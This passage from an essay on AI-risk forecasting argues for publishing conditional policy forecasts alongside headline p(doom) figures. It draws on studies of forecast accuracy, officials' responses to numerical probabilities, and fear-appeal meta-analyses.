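Suppose a policy costs $20 billion and cuts the risk of a $10 trillion loss by a quarter. It is worth its cost if the risk is above 20 / (0.25 × 10,000), or 0.8%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% should both support the policy, without having to settle their disagreement, and someone who puts it at 0.1% should oppose it.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend something close to this. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. The reader who asked about uncertainty would add that the policies should also help if the risk is high. The formula shows which policies pass both tests. Measures with small downsides and a large effect have a low threshold, so the unreliability of p(doom) hardly matters for them. For a measure as burdensome as a ten-year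 halt, the threshold may fall in the middle of the disputed range, where the objection applies in full.

### Most forecasts of AI progress were too low

Narayanan and Kapoor are more accepting of forecasts of AI milestones, because the outcomes are known soon enough to show who forecasts well. Many of those outcomes are now known, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and a reader who took "six months" from them to mean six to 18 months would have been about right.

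Some of the misses were large:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
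| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |

The scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

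In Todd's results, superforecasters predicted the pace of AI less accurately than AI experts did. This weakens the advice of Narayanan and Kapoor, who would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to trust anyone, because trained generalists have often outperformed specialists. The results don't show which group is better at forecasting catastrophe, since Todd scored forecasts of AI progress, revenue and use, and none was conditional on a policy.

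The misses do show an advantage of publishing the conditional forecasts. A forecaster might accept the Wave 9 medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100 (10% if progress is rapid, 2% if it is slow), treat rapid and slow progress as the only possibilities, and give rapid progress a 10% chance. The overall risk is then 2.8%. A reader who has seen how fast AI moved in 2026 might raise the chance of rapid progress to 40%, which gives an overall risk of 5.2%. If the forecaster had published only the 2.8%, the reader would know it was probably too low but couldn't correct it. The correction still depends on the 10% risk estimated for rapid progress, and people who thought rapid progress unlikely may not have thought hard about what it would bring.

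### Do decision-makers use them?

A former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold argues in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that the field should have shown results by now. Funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, have spent close to $100 million on forecasting, including tens of millions on the Forecasting Research Institute. For that money, the critic expects results as visible as the roughly 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity. The critic instead sees a tool without a clear use, which people keep funding because forecasting is fun and part of the movement's culture.

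Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, agreed with parts of the post in a reply. Rosenberg wrote that conditional policy forecasts, such as how much various safeguards would reduce the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, are often the most helpful kind for decision-makers. But tailoring them to decision-makers' needs is still a big challenge, and most targeted efforts to do so began in the last few years. Rosenberg has also been underwhelmed by how well typical experts and superforecasters predict AI capabilities.

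Rosenberg reports that the institute's work has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models, advice to senior American national security officials, and research at American and British agencies. Most of the details are confidential. The institute has shown them to its funders, but the public can't judge how much influence the work had.

In one public case, forecasts helped a funder decide what to measure. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, and progress on those tests turned out not to explain why people disagreed about the effects of AI. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, then invited proposals for better tests and cited the tournament. Its staff told the institute that the forecasts had played a part. The biology forecasts similarly helped researchers decide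 what to measure when they tested current models on virology. Neither case is an example of a government or company choosing a safer policy.

Secrecy is a plausible reason for the lack of other examples, since a company that changed its safety rules after a forecast might not want to explain why. But it also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a forecast changed a decision or was used to justify one that officials had already made. Nor can they tell whether a forecast made decision-makers more or less cautious. For example, a forecast that safeguards work well could have persuaded a company to release a model sooner.

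The critic answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it. Another commenter works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results. This commenter was confident that organisations with combined spending of over $100 billion a year are interested in forecasts, but expected the vast majority to do nothing substantive with them. The commenter knew of no randomised trials testing whether forecasts improve decisions, and was working on one.

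Some organisations have had rules against numerical forecasts. In a 2015 memorandum, the US military's Defense Intelligence Agency told analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to convey likelihood. Agencies may also need forecasts that draw on secret documents, which public panels can't see. Rosenberg expects AI forecasters to help, because officials could give them confidential files and ask the exact question they face. The clearest public evidence that conditional forecasts influence decisions is still Imperial College's Covid-19 modelling, but ministers received it alongside alarming news from hospitals.

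### How officials react to numbers

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports an experiment on the people who would have to act on such forecasts. Many in the field had feared that numbers would make guesses look scientific and so embolden officials to take risks. In one scenario, ISIS is holding three American aid workers in Syria, and special forces have planned a raid to rescue them. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site and that, if they were, a rescue was "very likely" to succeed. Others read 65% and 80% instead. Participants then rated their support for the raid, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

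These were the average ratings from 199 students on an advanced military course, most of them serving officers:

| | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the raid | 5.33 | 4.52 |
| Support for waiting | 3.14 | 4.11 |

Both differences are about half a standard deviation, which is a fairly large effect for changing a few words. Friedman and colleagues don't know why the wording has this effect. Confusion is an unlikely cause, because participants who saw numbers were no less confident in their choices. Perhaps participants could combine the two steps more easily when they saw numbers. A 65% chance followed by an 80% chance gives 52%, which sounds much worse than "likely" followed by "very likely".

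The effect was less consistent elsewhere. Another 208 officials rated this raid, a drone strike and aid to a foreign army, each in an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version. Numbers lowered their support by only 0.1 points on average, which could easily be due to chance. Only the neutral raid showed a significant difference among the nine versions. Among 1,458 members of the public, support fell by a clearly significant 0.45 points on average. The result for the neutral raid is solid, since it appeared in all three groups, but it would be rash to assume that numbers make officials more cautious in general.

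Numbers in this experiment also made people reluctant to act, but inaction isn't always cautious. For a company about to release a model, doubt about the proposed action and a wish for more information are both reasons to delay the release. In a government considering a treaty to pause AI, the same reactions could delay the treaty while development continues.

In a second experiment, officials estimated probabilities themselves, and those who had to use numbers did worse than those who chose from seven phrases. Their Brier scores were 14% higher, mainly because they were too certain. The worst forecasters accounted for most of the gap, which was not statistically significant among the better half. Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that the judgements of 1,894 national security officials improved significantly after two minutes of training.

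### Warnings with and without a remedy

Psychologists have studied the expected resignation for decades through fear appeals, which are messages that try to frighten people into avoiding a danger. Some also assure readers that the recommended action works. For example, a health leaflet might add that condoms prevent HIV infection. A forecast that a policy would halve the risk gives a minister similar assurance.

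Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, compare warnings with and without such assurances. They measure effects in standard deviations (*d*). An effect of 0.43 means the average person who saw the warning ended up closer to its advice than about 67% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

| | Experimental comparisons | With assurance | Without assurance |
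|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear* | 248 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* | 158 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Warnings were about twice as effective when they came with an assurance. The two results are not independent, because Bigsby and Albarracín reused more than half of the earlier samples. But they separated two kinds of assurance that Tannenbaum and colleagues had combined, and found that telling people the action works made a difference, while telling them they could do it did not. This favours policy forecasts, which are about whether an action works.

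The evidence that frightening forecasts cause resignation is weaker. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that frightening messages could lead people to avoid the subject or reject the message. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, and bare warnings still moved people towards the recommended action. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.23 even for messages that cast doubt on the recommended action. On this evidence, a bare probability of doom would persuade fewer people than one with a remedy, but it wouldn't make most people give up.

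A more alarming risk estimate may not help either. In 21 samples comparing moderately and very frightening messages, the very frightening ones worked no better. If that holds for AI, campaigners would gain more from showing that a policy works than from arguing that the risk is 30% rather than 10%.

This finding may not hold for AI. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's review were about health, and nearly half of the samples were of people aged 18 to 22. Someone who reads about tetanus can get vaccinated that week, but no official can bring about a treaty alone. Environmental messages are probably a closer match, because one person's action does little there too. Their average effect was only 0.06 in Bigsby and Albarracín's data, although Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated 0.24 for environmental and social topics.

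Most of the comparison is also between different experiments, so messages with an assurance may have differed from the others in other ways. Only 15 of the 84 papers in the later review varied the assurance within a single experiment. All these studies measured persuasion, and an assurance that a useless remedy works might persuade people just as well, so persuasiveness alone is not a reason to give a minister an assurance.

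### An experiment that would compare them directly

None of these studies compares a headline probability with policy forecasts. Friedman and colleagues gave both groups forecasts about a proposed action and changed only the format, while the studies of fear appeals mostly used verbal warnings. A direct test could combine elements of both designs.

Officials would read about a proposed licensing law for AI companies and learn that forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and the chance of the law passing at 25%. The experimenters would then randomly divide them into three groups:

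| Group | Risk with the law | Risk without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Headline only | Not given | Not given |
| Law works well | 2% | 6% |
| Law does little | 4.7% | 5.1% |

Both pairs of figures average to 5%, so every group would see the same overall probability. The forecasts would have to describe the law's causal effect. Everyone would read the same description of the law, so that hearing of a remedy couldn't by itself explain a difference between groups. Participants would say whether they supported the law, how much they would spend on it, whether they wanted more information and whether they thought anything could be done. Offering them a real briefing would test whether their actions matched their answers.

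The third group matters most because it helps show whether officials are using the forecasts to judge the law. They would be if support rose when the law was forecast to work well and fell when it was forecast to do little. If support rose in both groups that saw policy forecasts, seeing the extra numbers would be increasing support regardless of the law's predicted effect.

Such a study is feasible. In the 2022 review, the difference between warnings with and without an assurance was 0.17 standard deviations. An experimenter would need about 540 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size between two groups, or roughly 1,630 people for three groups. Friedman recruited more officials than that. But the study would test stated preferences about an imaginary law. To learn whether forecasts change real decisions, an agency would have to include them in a random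 selection of its briefings and track what happened, which would take years.

### The case for keeping a headline

People can remember one number and repeat it accurately, which they can't do with a table of 16 branches. A single probability for each danger also lets a government compare them. Policy forecasts can show that licences would cut AI risk by a third and that a hotline would cut nuclear risk by a quarter, but a treasury also needs to know how large each risk is to begin with to decide which problem deserves the money.

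Advice that only ranks the options has long hidden how likely the best one is to succeed. When General Stanley McChrystal asked President Obama for 40,000 more troops in Afghanistan in 2009, he wrote that they offered "the best prospect for success". As Friedman and colleagues point out, the best available chance may still be too low to justify sending the troops, and McChrystal never stated the chance in his report.

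A simple number can mislead, though. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers typically turn experts' precise numbers back into the vague fears they came from. A comparison would help, because someone who hears that nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5% is less likely to find 15% reassuring.

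A single headline probability is also harder to tailor than a conditional forecast. A company that wants to release a model can choose a condition that makes the release look safe, such as excellent safeguards or a rival with a similar model, while an opponent can assume no safeguards. Both forecasts may be honest, and the public will hear whichever one someone pays to publicize. A headline probability averages over every condition, so a forecaster can't pick a favorable one, but can still choose a convenient date or definition of catastrophe.

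Publishing the headline probability alongside the conditional forecasts makes this kind of selection easier to detect. Suppose a company advertises a risk of 0.4% with safeguards, and its forecasters also publish a headline risk of 1% and a 40% chance that the safeguards will be in force. Anyone can then calculate that the risk without safeguards, which the company left out, is (1% − 40% × 0.4%) / 60%, or 1.4%.
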